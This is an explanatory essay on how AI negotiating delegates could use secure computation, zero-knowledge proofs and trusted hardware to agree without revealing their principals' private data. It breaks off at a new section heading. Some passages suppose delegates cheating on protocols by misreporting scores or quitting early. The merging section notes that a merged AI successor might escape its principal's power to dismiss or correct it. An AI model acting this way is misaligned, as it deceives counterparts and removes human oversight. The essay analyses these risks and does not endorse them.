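# How AI delegates could cooperate without revealing private data, using secure computation, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

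## Why private data stands between AI delegates and agreement

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates and acts for a person, called its principal. To do this well, it must know things the principal would rather keep from the other side, such as how much they can pay, what they want most, how soon they need it, and what they would settle for. These facts are the principal's private data, which game theorists call the player's type. When two delegates meet, each knows its own principal's private data and can only guess at the other's, and many good deals fail as a result. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools that let parties compute with data they never show each other. It is an open question how far these tools could help AI delegates reach joint decisions.

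AI delegates already negotiate for users. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists insurance pricing, procurement contracts and financial services among the settings where language models do this, and gives the example of a woman whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium while hiding her $3,000 budget. Researchers have also begun to build tests for these delegates, such as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which evaluates personal agents that bargain for their owners under privacy constraints.

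### Two delegates and a fence

Suppose the fence between Ana's garden and Ben's has fallen down, and a new one costs $3,000. Ana would pay up to $2,000, because she plans to sell her house in the spring. Ben would pay up to $1,400. Together they would pay up to $3,400, so any split in which Ben pays between $1,000 and $1,400 leaves both of them better off than having no fence. Each sends a delegate to negotiate the split, with instructions to keep the limit secret.

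Ana's delegate has to guess Ben's limit. Suppose it thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $1,000 and $2,000, and it can make one final offer. If it asks Ben for x dollars and he accepts, Ana pays 3,000 − x and gains x − 1,000. The chance that Ben's limit is at least x is (2,000 − x)/1,000. Her expected gain is the product of the two, which peaks at x = 1,500, where an even chance of gaining $500 is worth $250 on average. A lower request of $1,200 would succeed four times in five but earn her only $160 on average. So the delegate asks for $1,500, Ben's delegate refuses, and they make no deal.

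Neither delegate made a mistake. Some split would have suited both wherever Ben's limit fell within that range, but Ana's best offer still fails in half the cases. Powell (2006), writing about states on the brink of war, calls this a risk-return trade-off because a bigger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for whoever makes it.

Experimenters use a simple version of the same structure. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a seller has a widget that costs 40 units of play money to produce, and a buyer values it at 90. Any price between 40 and 90 benefits both, but the seller doesn't know the buyer's valuation and the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost.

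### Why they do not simply ask

The standard explanation comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when they could agree to the same outcome and avoid the costs of war. Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects to gain $30 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects to gain $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

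In Fearon's account, rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so two of them can both be this confident only if one knows something the other doesn't. But both would gain if they shared their information, agreed on the odds and split the money. Private information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something must also stop them from sharing it.

One of the two main causes Fearon found is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. In his model, one state can announce what it would fight for before the other makes a demand. If states can bluff without penalty, the announcement has no effect, because every state would use tough words if they led the listener to demand less. The listener therefore learns nothing from them. Ben's delegate can declare that $1,100 is the limit, but so could the delegate of a man who would happily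 pay $1,900. States sometimes make their claims believable by doing something expensive that a less determined state might not risk, such as mobilising troops, but this can also bring on the war that everyone wanted to avoid.

The other cause is the inability to make a binding promise, meaning a promise that the agent cannot later break. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Here nobody hides anything. The gunslingers understand each other perfectly and still can't make a deal. (Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, but found this less convincing, since the parties can usually add a side payment.)

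Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) applies this analysis to advanced AI systems and adds that two agents may also fail to agree because each has committed in advance to accepting only certain settlements, and the commitments clash. More intelligence does not obviously help with that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis, because two parties can hold different and equally reasonable ideas of a fair agreement. Tools for protecting private data do little about that kind of failure and are better suited to the first of Fearon's causes.

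### What the truth costs

Honesty is an obvious remedy, but it can hurt the person who discloses. If Ben's delegate could prove that his limit was $1,400, Ana's delegate would ask for $1,399, and nearly all the benefit of the deal would go to her. Ana has more to lose, because once Ben's delegate knows that she has to sell in the spring, it can stall until she gives in. If the talks collapse, Ben will still know this, and he may mention it to the people who come to view the house.

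*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes how a seller's pricing depends on what it knows about its customers. With a precise estimate of what one shopper would pay, the seller can set a personal price. With a rough ranking of shoppers, it can charge different groups different prices. A seller who knows nothing has to charge everyone the same price, and shoppers who would have paid more keep the difference. A shopping agent that lets slip its principal's budget therefore brings the seller closer to setting a personal price.

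Revealing private information can also weaken the advantage it gives, as in Fearon's example of the war of 1904. Before the war, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, and most historians think its government would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. Simply telling the Russians how good the Japanese forces were would not have persuaded them. Explaining how Japan planned to win might have, but it would also have made the plan less likely to work.

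The other side has no reason to believe the claim, and the evidence that would make it believable is itself worth stealing. An inventor has the same problem when selling an idea, because a buyer who has heard it no longer needs to pay for it.

Clifton distinguishes how strong a party is from the secret technology that makes it strong. If parties could prove their strength alone, many would do so without any pressure. The strongest would gain by proving it, the next strongest would then have to do the same or be thought weaker than they are, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It breaks down when parties can't prove their strength without revealing the technology, and Clifton notes that restricting a disclosure to the harmless part may be difficult. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that reveal their secrets only if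 certain conditions are met.

### The proposal to merge

Some writers on advanced AI have suggested a more drastic way out, in which the bargainers stop being separate parties. The idea rests on the notion of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that better-liked outcomes get higher numbers. Two utility functions can go into a weighted sum:

U = w · U(Ana) + (1 − w) · U(Ben)

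where w, between 0 and 1, says how much Ana's preferences count. Suppose a tall fence scores 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben, a low wall 0 for Ana and 10 for Ben, and a hedge 7 for each. With equal weights the hedge wins with 7, against 5 for either alternative. Set w at 0.8, and the tall fence wins with 8, while the hedge still scores 7. Whoever settles the weights has settled a good part of the argument.

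In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because each side knows different things. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but must then keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without that problem by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and transferring "all information and physical assets" to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

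Dai soon found problems with the proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and another that needs 60% to become staples. A successor that weighted both goals equally would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed and abandon the other, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. Dai's second example shows that differing beliefs also cause problems. Two AIs face a locked safe, each 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each thinks its own guess is worth trying, but a successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance and try neither. Critch (2017) later showed that when two parties with different beliefs build a machine to act for both, an efficient machine has to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and shift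 their relative priority over time. A fixed weighted sum is therefore a convenient simplification.

The idea's popular name, "values handshake", comes from Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), in which a newly built superintelligence negotiates with its model of an older rival. The rival explains that some pairs of superintelligences perform this handshake, after which both pursue the average of their two value systems. Others agree to leave the weaker party alone in its own star system, with its values intact.

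The conflict between merging and secrecy came up in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a June 2017 post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that sufficiently rational AIs would never fight, even if one was friendly to humans and the other wanted only paperclips: "they will instantly merge into a new SI [superintelligence] with a combined utility function". The two would bargain over a design, build the joint AI where both could watch, gradually move their resources into it, and shut themselves down. When asked how to combine two utility functions, the commenter proposed a weighted sum, with weights set by bargaining.

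Another commenter, citing Fearon, argued that an AI that might have to fight has reason to exaggerate its strength, and that a shortage of information bad enough to cause a fight might also stop the parties from agreeing to exchange information. The first writer proposed that if A claims a hidden advantage, B should promise A a larger share on condition that the claim passes a check. B would make the promise believable by building it into a successor AI while A watches.

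Another objection was that B can show A the promise is real only by exposing the successor's source code, which would also reveal whatever B was hiding. Both sides would have to share all their information, and each would need proof that the arbiter controlled every relevant resource. By this argument, the AIs would need to have merged already before they could bargain about merging. A separate objection was that A gives something away merely by mentioning that it has an advantage. The first writer agreed that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem but still expected AIs to find a way to serve their common interest.

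The sceptical reply seems right about the procedure as described, in which one side inspects the other by reading its code. But it does not show that every check must work that way.

Dai's later *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to humans in a different way. Ana can dismiss her own delegate, but she might not be able to dismiss a merged successor that also belongs to Ben. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) raises the more basic objection that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and it compares reading another AI's source code to reading a person's MRI scan.

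### Full and partial merging

Dai originally described full merging, in which the delegates hand all their resources and decisions to one successor that pursues a weighted sum of their utility functions. Writers still dispute whether anything prevents this. Full merging also gives the successor the delegates' private data, which is a problem for anyone with a secret to keep.

Partial merging requires much less. The delegates agree on a joint policy for a limited range of matters, and they keep their own data, values and remaining powers. The policy is a rule that sets out what each delegate will do in each situation it covers. For example, Ana's and Ben's delegates could agree to build the fence if the two limits together cover its price, and to share the surplus equally. With limits of $2,000 and $1,400, the surplus is $400, so Ana pays $1,800 and Ben pays $1,200. The rule does not use the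 date of Ana's house sale, and it gives neither delegate a say in anything beyond the fence.

The calculation needs both limits, though, and a delegate that does it in the ordinary way sees the other's number. Secure computation, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware offer ways around this, and each addresses a different problem.

- *What should we do jointly?* Secure multiparty computation is a protocol by which parties compute a function of their inputs and learn only its output.
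- *Is your claim true?* A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
- *What program is running?* A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that hides a running program and its data even from the machine's owner, and the chip can sign a statement identifying that program.

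## Secure multiparty computation: choosing a joint policy from hidden preferences

Ana and Ben have agreed to build the fence and now have to decide when to start. Work would begin next week under plan A, next month under plan B, and in the summer under plan C. Each delegate scores the plans from 0 to 10 on its principal's behalf. Their joint policy is to add the scores with equal weights and carry out the plan with the highest total.

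| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben's delegate | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 9 |

Plan B wins. But Ana's scores drop with every delay, so anyone who saw them would guess that she is in a hurry, which her delegate wants to hide. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets the two delegates find out that plan B wins without either seeing the other's row of the table.

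### The ideal mediator

The delegates could hire a mediator, a trusted third party who would take both lists in private, add them up, announce "B" and forget the rest. But mediators are not always trustworthy. Townsend (2025), in *Designs of Financial Infrastructure Utilizing Encryption*, describes an abuse in telephone auctions of securities. The seller, who runs the auction, tells one dealer that a rival has just offered slightly more, then tells the rival the same thing, and neither can check.

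Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing the real world, where the parties can only send each other messages, with an ideal world that has a perfectly honest mediator. The protocol counts as secure if a dishonest party can do no more harm in the real world than it could in the ideal one, where it can only choose what to tell the mediator and receive the output.

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, reject the simpler approach of defining security as a list of everything that must not happen, because it is never obvious when the list is complete. An auction shows how easily such a list could omit something. With some kinds of encryption, a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101, outbidding the rival even though the rival's bid stays secret. The comparison with the ideal world rules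 this out, because all the bidders there submit their bids before they learn anything.

To prove that a protocol meets the standard, cryptographers write a program called a simulator. It gets only what Ana's delegate would have in the ideal world, which is the delegate's own scores and the answer "B". From these it must forge a record of the messages that the delegate would see in the real protocol. If no practical test can distinguish the forgeries from genuine records, Ana's delegate can learn nothing from the genuine messages that it couldn't have worked out from its own scores and the answer. MPC does not hide what the output implies, so Ana's delegate can still infer from B's win that Ben prefers B to A by at least two points.

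Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, call the two basic guarantees correctness and privacy. Correctness means that parties who cheat can influence the result no more than they could by talking to the mediator. Privacy means that they learn only what they could compute from the mediator's output. Halpern and Pass note that this definition leaves out incentives, so it does not settle whether a self-interested delegate would tell even an ideal mediator the truth.

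### Adding scores that nobody can see

The most direct way to build such a protocol is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. The delegates do their arithmetic modulo 101, meaning they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 108 becomes 7.

Ana's delegate gives plan A a score of 7. To hide the score, it draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, and works out what it must add to get 7, subtracting 101 from any total above 100. The answer is 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, and 108 − 101 = 7. It keeps the 60 and sends the 48 to Ben's delegate. A score of 3 would also have produced 48 if the random number had been 56, as would a score of 9 if it had been 62. Since each random number was equally likely, the 48 alone doesn't help Ben's delegate work out Ana's score.

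Ben's delegate splits its own score for plan A, which is 1, into 30 and 72. It sends the 30 and keeps the 72. Each delegate now adds the two shares it holds for plan A:

- Ana's delegate: 60 + 30 = 90
- Ben's delegate: 48 + 72 = 120, which is 19 on the clock

The shares 90 and 19 add up to 109, which is 8 modulo 101, the correct total for plan A. Each delegate holds one share of this total, and neither has seen the other's score. They do the same for plans B and C. Once they have handed out the shares, the delegates don't need to communicate to add them or to multiply them by a number both know, so unequal weights would be no harder. To count Ana's preferences three times as heavily as Ben's, each delegate would triple its share of Ana's score before adding.

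### Why the totals must stay hidden

With only two parties, combining the shares at this point to read off the three totals would reveal each party's scores to the other. Ana's delegate would see that plan B's total was 11, subtract its own 5, and learn that Ben's score was 6. It could do the same for the other two plans. Townsend points out the same weakness in an encrypted two-bidder auction that ends by revealing the difference between the bids. With more than two parties, a total protects each party's score unless all the others pool what they know.

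The delegates therefore have to find the largest total while all three are still in shares, and open only the winner's name. This is harder than adding because a share reveals nothing about the size of the number behind it. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) gives a method that reduces comparing two numbers to finding one binary digit. No total in the example can exceed 20, so for any two totals d and s, 32 + d − s is at least 32 if d is at least as large as s, and below 32 otherwise. Its sixth binary digit from the right, which counts 32s, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

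- B against A: 32 + 11 − 8 = 35, which is 100011 in binary, so B is ahead.
- A against B: 32 + 8 − 11 = 29, which is 011101 in binary, so A is behind.

Opening the 35 would reveal the gap between the totals, so the delegates first disguise it with a random number that neither of them knows but whose binary digits they hold in shares. They open the disguised number, then remove the disguise digit by digit, working on shares, until they hold shares of the one digit they need. The random number must be much larger than the number it hides, so a real system needs a far bigger clock than 101. Bogetoft and colleagues used a modulus of 65 binary digits to compare numbers of 32 binary digits.

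### Multiplying with a prepared triple

Removing the disguise takes multiplication, and so does the next step, which is to select the higher total for comparison with plan C's without finding out which plan it belongs to. The delegates now hold shares of x = 1, which records that B beat A, and of y = 3, B's lead. The higher total is 8 + xy, where 8 is A's total. This gives 11 here, and would have given 8 if x had been 0.

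Neither delegate can work out xy alone. Each number is the sum of two shares, so their product includes terms that multiply one delegate's share by the other's. The delegates get round this with three numbers they prepared earlier: a random a, a random b, and the product ab. They hold all three in shares, and neither knows any of them. Take a = 20 and b = 33, so that ab = 660, which is 54 on the clock. The delegates open two differences:

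- x − a = 1 − 20 = −19, which is 82
- y − b = 3 − 33 = −30, which is 71

Because a and b are random and the delegates use them only once, 82 and 71 give nothing away. The product then follows from an identity of school algebra:

xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

On the right-hand side, the delegates hold ab, a and b in shares and know both differences. Each delegate can therefore multiply its shares by the differences and add the results on its own. Only one delegate adds the last term, so that it is counted once. The four terms are 54, 80, 6 and 65, which add up to 205, or 3 after reduction by the modulus.

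| | True value, which neither sees | Ana's delegate holds | Ben's delegate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| b | 33 | 90 | 44 |
| ab | 54 | 77 | 78 |
| xy | 3 | 100 | 4 |

The triples do not depend on the fence, so the delegates can prepare a stock of them before the talks begin, either with a slower protocol or with help from an outside dealer. Each multiplication requires a new triple.

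Addition and multiplication are enough for any calculation with a fixed number of steps, because they can reproduce the logical operations that make up every digital circuit. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, then xy is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0.

The delegates compare the higher total with plan C's. B's total is higher again, and they reveal its name. They should keep the result of the first comparison hidden until then. If C had won overall, they would have learned more from knowing that B beat A than from the mediator's answer alone.

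### Garbled circuits

Andrew Yao introduced secure computation in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. In talks over the next few years, he described a different method, the garbled circuit, in which one party scrambles the whole calculation and the other carries it out without seeing the underlying values.

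In the fence example, Ana's delegate could do the scrambling. It writes the rule "add the scores and name the winner" as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. For every wire, it picks two random keys, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. An AND gate has four possible pairs of inputs, so the delegate makes a table of four rows. In each row, it encrypts the key for the correct output with the two keys for that pair of inputs. It then shuffles the rows.

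Ben's delegate receives all the tables, along with the keys for Ana's bits. These keys are random strings, so it can't tell whether each one represents a 0 or a 1. It also needs the keys for its own bits, but asking for them openly would reveal Ben's scores to Ana's delegate. If Ana's delegate instead sent both keys for each of Ben's bits, Ben's delegate could run the circuit on as many different sets of scores as it liked and piece together Ana's list. A procedure called oblivious transfer solves both problems. The sender offers two secrets, and the receiver gets only the one it chooses, without the sender learning which.

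With one key for each input wire, Ben's delegate can unlock exactly one row in the first gate's table. That row gives it one key for the next gate, and it continues gate by gate to the end. It then uses a short list from Ana's delegate to translate the final keys into the name of a plan.

With secret sharing, the parties must exchange messages each time one multiplication depends on the result of another, which is slow when they are far apart. A garbled circuit needs only a few exchanges, however long the calculation is, but Ana's delegate must send tables for the whole circuit and make new ones for each run.

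For twenty years, all of this was mostly theory. Evans and colleagues measure progress from Fairplay, an early system from 2004. The largest task its creators reported, finding the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each, took 4,383 gates and more than seven seconds. Since then, MPC protocols have become over 100,000 times faster.

### What is possible, and against whom

Yao's method lets two parties compute any function they can write as a circuit of fixed size. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) extended the result to any number of parties, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a cheater to solve. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) showed that a group can be secure even against a cheater with unlimited computing power if enough of its members are honest and each pair can communicate privately. In principle, then, the members of a group can compute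 for themselves anything that an ideal mediator could compute for them.

How much the delegates can promise one another depends on what the dishonest members do. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but studies every message for clues. The steps described so far protect the two delegates if both are at least semi-honest. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. For example, Ben's delegate could add 3 to its share of plan C's total just before the comparison, raising the total from 9 to 12. Plan C would then win without Ana's delegate detecting the change.

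Stronger protocols catch this. In one common design, every shared number comes with a check value that depends on a secret key, which is also split into shares among the delegates. A delegate that alters its share can't make the matching change to the check value except by a lucky guess. But Ben's delegate can cheat more easily by scoring plan B at 0 from the start, which makes the totals 8, 5 and 9, so plan C wins. No MPC protocol prevents this, because the ideal mediator would have accepted that score too.

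Some protocols aim for a middle standard, under which a party may succeed in cheating but the others will catch it with a known probability. These protocols need fewer resources to run and suit parties that would face serious consequences if caught.

The number of dishonest parties also matters. If they are malicious, the general results are as follows.

| Dishonest parties | What the honest parties can count on |
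|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Privacy, and a correct result that nobody can withhold |
| Fewer than half | The same, if the parties also have a broadcast channel that delivers one message to everybody |
| Half or more | Privacy and correctness under cryptographic assumptions, but the dishonest parties can stop the others from getting the result |

The threshold of one half comes from Adi Shamir's form of secret sharing. To share the number 7 among three servers, a delegate picks a random straight line whose height at zero is 7, such as 7 + 40x, and gives each server one point on it. On the 101-hour clock, the heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 47, 87 and 26. Any two servers can combine their points to recover the line and find the 7, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. If the servers add the heights of two such lines, they get points on another straight line. If they multiply the heights,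 they get points on a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so three servers are just enough. In general, a scheme that keeps a secret from any t servers needs 2t + 1 servers to multiply, so t must be less than half the total.

Two delegates can't meet this condition if either is dishonest, because a majority of two is both of them. The bottom row of the table then applies.

### The delegate that leaves early

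Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty* that the weakness in the bottom row is unavoidable. The proof concerns the simple task of flipping a coin by exchanging messages. At any moment each party has a fallback, the result it would settle on if the other went silent. The two fallbacks are independent before the parties communicate, so they often disagree, but they have to match at the end. Somewhere in between, one party's fallback must start to predict the other's, and a cheating party can then quit if it dislikes its own fallback.

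Cleve described a set of such quitting strategies and averaged their effects. In a protocol of r rounds whose honest parties always agree, at least one strategy shifts the other party's coin away from even odds by 1/(8r + 2) or more. With 100 rounds, that is about an eighth of a percentage point. More rounds make the bias smaller but never remove it. The result extends to larger groups in which half the members are faulty. A mediator could flip a fair coin, so no general method can give two parties everything a mediator would. Cryptographers have since found some functions that two parties can compute fairly, but these are exceptions.

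A small bias in a coin flip may not matter much, but the choice of a plan is more vulnerable to a delegate quitting early, because the answer usually arrives all at once. As Evans and colleagues explain, one party in any two-party protocol learns the result before the other and can refuse to send the last message. If Ana's delegate stops after getting the answer first, it knows that B would have won, and therefore something about Ben's preferences, while Ben's delegate knows only that the protocol stopped. Ana's delegate could then blame a fault, ask to start again, and enter different scores.

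The delegates can limit the damage by agreeing that no plan takes effect until both have the result, and that a delegate that quits cannot return with new scores. Ana's delegate would then gain a little information by quitting, but not control over the decision. The delegates could also bring in outside servers, so that the computation has an honest majority even if one server misbehaves. Denmark's sugar-beet growers used this kind of arrangement.

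### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contract to Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union cut its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move to farms where beet was still profitable. The growers' association and Danisco wanted a national auction in which each farmer would state how much production they would buy or sell at every possible price. The auctioneer would find the price at which supply met demand.

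Nobody was well placed to be the auctioneer. The bids would show how productive each farm was and how well it was doing, and Danisco could have used this when negotiating prices with the same farmers. But Danisco would not stay out of the process, because some of the contracts were security for debts to it. A consultancy would have been expensive, and everyone would still have had to agree on how it should guard the data.

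Bogetoft and colleagues replaced the auctioneer with three servers, one each for Danisco, the growers' association and the research project. Each farmer's computer split the bid into shares and encrypted them before sending them. No single server could read a bid, but any two working together could. The servers added up supply and demand using the shares, then searched for the price where the two matched by repeatedly halving the range. If demand exceeded supply at the middle price, they continued in the upper half. With 4,000 possible prices, this took about 12 secure comparisons.

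Here the servers could safely announce the result of every comparison. They were going to publish the final price anyway, and anyone who knows it can work out whether demand exceeded supply at every other price. Ana's and Ben's delegates can't assume that their final result would reveal the intermediate ones, and this greatly affects how much computation they need.

The computation ran on three ordinary laptops on 14 January 2008. The 1,229 bidders submitted bids made up of about 9 million separate numbers, and about 25,000 tons of production rights were traded. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reported that the three machines found the price from some 2,400 bids without decrypting them.

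The designers accepted a weak form of security. They assumed that all three servers would follow the protocol, and they didn't guard against farmers tampering with the bidding software, because they judged the risk too small to justify the extra protection. This was reasonable for their purpose, since none of the three organisations suspected the others of sabotage and none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. Bogetoft and colleagues describe the result as a way to "choose not to know". Two AI delegates with more at stake and no shared history would have less reason to trust each other's software.

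The designers also considered a cheaper scheme in which one party would strip the names from the encrypted bids and another would decrypt them. They rejected it because even anonymous bids show how much farmers would trade at prices other than the final one, which is valuable to a company that is the only buyer. In a survey after the bidding, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

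### Seventeen agents on a laptop

The sugar-beet auction settled a single number, but negotiators often have to settle many issues together. They can't score every possible agreement, because 30 yes-or-no issues allow more than a billion. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, tested how well MPC works for such negotiations. In their model, each agent puts a private value on every issue, each issue uses part of a common budget, and the group looks for the package within that budget that has the highest total value.

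An earlier protocol, by Fujita, Ito and Klein, searched for the package by starting from a random agreement, repeatedly adding or dropping one issue, and keeping the change if the total value rose. The agents' individual values stayed in shares, but everyone could see each proposal and whether it was kept, so someone who watched for long enough could start to infer what the agents wanted.

Sakuma and colleagues hid the search as well. Their computation works out both possibilities and uses a hidden 0 or 1 to select between them, as Ana's and Ben's delegates did when they carried forward the higher total. If it branched on a secret instead, the choice of branch would reveal the secret. The researchers also tried simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse agreement to avoid getting stuck. The usual acceptance rule uses exponentials and division, which are slow to compute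 on shares, so they compared a hidden random number with thresholds fixed in advance.

They ran negotiations among 2 to 17 agents on one laptop, with at most 100 search steps. These are the simulated annealing results for 17 agents.

| | Proposals visible | Everything hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 677 seconds | 10,659 seconds |
| Data exchanged | 71 gigabytes | 2.3 terabytes |

Hiding the search made the negotiation about 16 times slower, bringing it to nearly three hours. All the parties ran on the same machine, so the times include no network delay. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about five hours.

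Little of the measured time went on the agents' preferences. With 16 agents, adding up their values took about 5% of the time, and deciding whether to accept a proposal took 4%. Generating random numbers that nobody could see took 70%, up from 33% with two agents. The authors name updating the stored agreement as the other main use of time, at 8%, although in their timings creating new proposals took longer, at 11%.

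They estimate that running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the group should make it about four times as long. But the steps they timed took about 500 seconds with 8 agents and about 7,500 with 16, a fifteenfold increase. It would be risky to assume the method scales smoothly to 50 or 100 agents.

The protocol also relies on two servers that hold the shares, and if they collude, they can recover every agent's values. At the end, it reveals the total value of the agreement along with the agreement itself. This does little harm among 17 agents, but when only two negotiate, each can subtract its own value from the total and learn the other's.

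The auction handled over a thousand bidders on hardware from 2008 because its servers mostly added numbers and could reveal the results of the few comparisons they made. The negotiation was slow because it had to hide a long search. Delegates can avoid much of this work by agreeing openly on a short list of plans and keeping only the scores secret. Ana's and Ben's delegates need three additions and two comparisons. Each delegate computes its scores on its own machine, because running its neural network inside the protocol would take far more computation than everything else combined.

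## Zero-knowledge proofs: checking a counterpart's claim without seeing the evidence

Secure computation hides the delegates' inputs, but it gives neither delegate a reason to believe what the other says. Ben's delegate might claim that Ben has the money for his share, or that its own software never stalls on purpose. Ana's delegate could ask for evidence, such as a bank statement or the program's code, but that would reveal far more than whether the claim is true.

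*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of TargetSmart, a data consultancy for Democratic campaigns. An investment firm approached TargetSmart about funding a partnership or merger and asked for confidential details. TargetSmart handed over its source code, client information and contract terms. According to the lawsuit that followed, the investor was representing TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to it, despite having signed a non-disclosure agreement.

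Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, make this kind of disclosure unnecessary. One party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, and the proof has three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can always convince the verifier.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
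- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

### Proving knowledge of a secret number

Suppose a public directory lists the number 13 under the name of Ana's delegate. The delegate calculated it from a secret number, 7, and can prove its identity by showing that it knows the secret. It could send the 7 to Ben's delegate, but Ben's delegate could then impersonate it. In 1991, Claus Schnorr published a way to prove knowledge of the secret without revealing it.

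The arithmetic is modulo 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because the cycle has 11 steps, 2 is said to have order 11, and adding 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result. The public value 13 is the seventh power. Computing 13 from the exponent 7 takes a few multiplications, but recovering the exponent means finding 13's place in the cycle, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy when the cycle has 11 steps, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to solve it when the cycle is long enough.

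The proof has four steps:

1. Ana's delegate picks a random number, here 5, keeps it secret, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which is 9.
2. Ben's delegate replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, here 3.
3. Ana's delegate multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number: 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. It subtracts multiples of 11 and sends the remainder, 4.
4. Ben's delegate checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³. The left side is 16. On the right, 13³ is 12, and 9 × 12 = 108, which is also 16. It accepts.

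The two sides match because, modulo 23, 9 is 2⁵ and 13 is 2⁷. The right side is therefore 2⁵⁺²¹, or 2²⁶, which equals 2⁴.

A cheat that doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge. If it guesses that the challenge will be 3, it can choose the response 4 in advance and work backwards to the first message that makes the check succeed, which is 9. It can't answer any other challenge, because anyone who could answer two challenges after the same first message could also calculate the secret. For example, after a first message of 9, the correct responses to challenges of 3 and 5 are 4 and 7. Raising the challenge by 2 raises the response by 3, so twice the secret must equal 3 modulo 11. The secret must therefore be 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 and 14 − 11 = 3.

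The cheat therefore passes with probability 1/11. Ten repetitions would cut this to about one in 26 billion. Real systems instead replace the 11 with a prime of more than 70 digits, which makes it practically impossible to pass by a lucky guess or to find the secret by searching.

Working backwards also explains why the proof reveals nothing about the secret. Anyone can pick a challenge of 6 and a response of 2, then calculate that the first message must be 16. The result passes the check, even though making it didn't require the secret. Forgeries made from randomly chosen challenges and responses look exactly like records of genuine proofs, so the records can't contain any information about the 7. Ben's delegate is convinced only because it received the first message before it chose the challenge.

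This argument assumes that the verifier chooses its challenges at random. The prover also needs a new random number each time, since two responses based on the same number would reveal the secret. A common technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, replaces the back-and-forth with a single message that anyone can check. The prover calculates the challenge itself by putting its first message through a hash function, which scrambles any message into a number that nobody can predict.

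An early proposal on an online forum used zero-knowledge proofs to give AI agents reputations. After each deal, someone would publish the result under anonymous tokens, and an agent could later prove to a chosen partner that one of the tokens was its own. But an agent could choose to reveal only the records of deals it had honoured.

### Sealing a budget and proving that it is large enough

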